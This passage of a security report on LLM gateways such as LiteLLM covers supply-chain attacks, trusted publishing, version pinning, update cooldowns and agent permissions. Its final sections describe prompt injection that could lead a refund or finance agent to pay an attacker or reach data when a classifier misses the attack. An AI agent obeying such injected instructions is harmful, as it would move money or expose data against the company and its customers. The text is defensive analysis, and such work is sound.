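Removing credentials helps even where separation is impossible. Shriki found that an attacker who controls a gateway can often compromise the cloud environment around it. If the gateway's cloud account can only call models, that attacker gains much less access. Giving each application its own provider key with a low spending limit would also reduce the loss.

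The October attack on LiteLLM shows how easily a company can overlook a powerful credential. The aims for the new release pipeline in Dholakia and Jaffer's *April townhall updates* included limiting what each package could access and reducing the number of secrets. But the company's experimental system for running AI agents was outside that pipeline. According to Jensen and Wang, the system needed a GitHub token only to propose code changes, yet it held one with all the powers of the organisation's owner. GitHub didn't require a second login step for sensitive actions taken with that token. If the token had only allowed proposing changes, the approval rules would probably have stopped the attacker.

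### Trusted publishing

Anyone who has an ordinary PyPI token for a package can publish that package. With trusted publishing, the maintainers instead register a particular build workflow with PyPI. When that workflow runs, the build service confirms the workflow's identity and PyPI issues a short-lived credential, so the project has no permanent token for an attacker to steal.

This would probably have prevented the March releases of LiteLLM, and it would have made the May release of Guardrails AI harder. It takes little work for a project that already builds its packages on a supported service. PyPI lists four such services, including GitHub and GitLab but not CircleCI, which LiteLLM used for its builds in March. LiteLLM presumably had to move its publishing step before it could adopt the system.

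*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, which mozilla.ai published after the March attack, claimed that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that nobody could use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious version of the company's own package, any-llm. LiteLLM's October release is a counterexample to the broader claim, because the attacker used staff accounts to redirect, start and approve the release process. Trusted publishing prevents the theft of a stored publishing token, but the project still has to protect the accounts that control the workflow.

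### Pinned versions and delayed upgrades

Pinning kept the March malware out of some companies that used LiteLLM. LangWatch's *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* (2026) reports that none of its customers were affected because its lock files prevented automatic upgrades. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with how lock files work.

Pinning also mattered for Docker images in October. The German site KIberblick reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to malicious images. A company that chose "main-stable" for safety could have downloaded the malware, which it would have avoided by naming an older version by number.

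A company that pins its software still has to upgrade eventually, and a cooldown makes it wait until other people have had time to examine a release. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites the developer William Woodruff, who examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week. PyPI stopped distributing each of the three malicious releases of LiteLLM and Guardrails AI within about two and a half hours, so a one-day delay would have kept them out of new Python installs. But a cooldown in a Python installer doesn't apply to Docker images, so a company that followed the "latest" tag would have needed a separate rule for those.

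Critics doubt that cooldowns would work if everyone used them. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that cooldowns depend on less careful people installing a release first and suffering the consequences. The March attack fits this argument, because McMahon found the malware after a plug-in had immediately installed it. But PyPI also works with researchers who routinely scan packages and can find malware without falling victim to it. If everybody waited three days, these researchers would still have those three days to scan, though malware they couldn't recognise might go undetected for longer than it does now.

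### The conflict with fast patching

A cooldown delays security fixes along with every other update. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that every hour of delay gives attackers another hour to exploit an unpatched flaw. This is why insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, rejects the claim that cooldowns have no downside.

The length of the cooldown matters. With a three-day cooldown, companies would have had four days to install the fix for LiteLLM's database flaw before Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit it, but with a seven-day cooldown they could not have installed it until the day of that attempt.

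Some update tools let security fixes through to avoid this problem. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, now waits three days by default but exempts security updates. The exemption works only if the tool's data identifies a release as a security fix. GitHub's global database did not list the LiteLLM flaw until five days after the fix, although LiteLLM's own page already had the advisory. Until then, a tool that relied on the database would have treated the fix as a routine release. For a gateway, it therefore seems worth having someone follow the project's own security notices and override the cooldown by hand.

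Defenders usually have more time than this. Among the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026, Garrity found a median of 80 days between publication of the CVE and the first evidence of exploitation. But attackers had exploited 23% of them by the day the CVE was published, and they also exploited LiteLLM's database flaw quickly. A short cooldown before upgrading, with exceptions, suits this pattern better than upgrading instantly or waiting several weeks.

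LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks start after a fix is released rather than after the advisory is published. In October it tested its planned private registry with the fix for a critical flaw that affected only gateways with an enterprise licence. Customers could get the fix from 6 October, before its public release on 27 October.

During the trial, LiteLLM had to build, test and publish every release twice, and for three weeks its release engineers spent most of their time preparing and testing fixes for older versions. The secrecy lasted a week longer than planned because the company struggled to reach every customer and make sure each had upgraded.

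The rush to release fixes may also have weakened another defence. Jensen and Wang explain that LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in the week of the October attack to allow more frequent releases and more fixes for older versions. The private trial was under way at the time, although LiteLLM doesn't say it was the reason. The attacker could have removed the rule anyway, but the relaxed rule made the malicious release look more like normal work. A project needs enough staff to patch quickly without loosening its release checks.

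### Permissions that hold when a detector fails

None of the measures above would stop a classifier from missing an attack, but a company can limit the damage. If a refund assistant can look up orders but needs a person's approval to send money, an injected instruction can't make it pay an attacker, even if the classifier misses it. A company can also withhold personal data the model doesn't need. An assistant that receives an order number instead of the customer's full record can't reveal the address, even if Presidio would have missed it.

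Permissions can also depend on who makes the request. LiteLLM describes a finance agent shared by several business units, where the gateway applies each requester's access rules. A prompt injection might still mislead the agent, but the agent could reach only what the requester was allowed to see.

Such rules are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. According to Shriki, the login flaw in LiteLLM's connection to external tools let outsiders reach any tool the company had opened to every user. It is therefore safer for each tool to enforce its own limits too, for example through a database account that can read orders but not change them.

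Strict permissions make an agent slower and less useful, and people who have to approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading what they approve. Strict permissions also change whether a guardrail is worth having. In the earlier example, the company would lose $100,000 a year without a guardrail. If better permissions cut the loss from each attack from $5,000 to $500, the annual loss falls to $10,000, and a guardrail that stops 60% of attacks saves only $6,000. That is slightly more than the expected compromise cost of an isolated guardrail, $4,000, but far less than the $40,000 for one that runs beside the company's keys.
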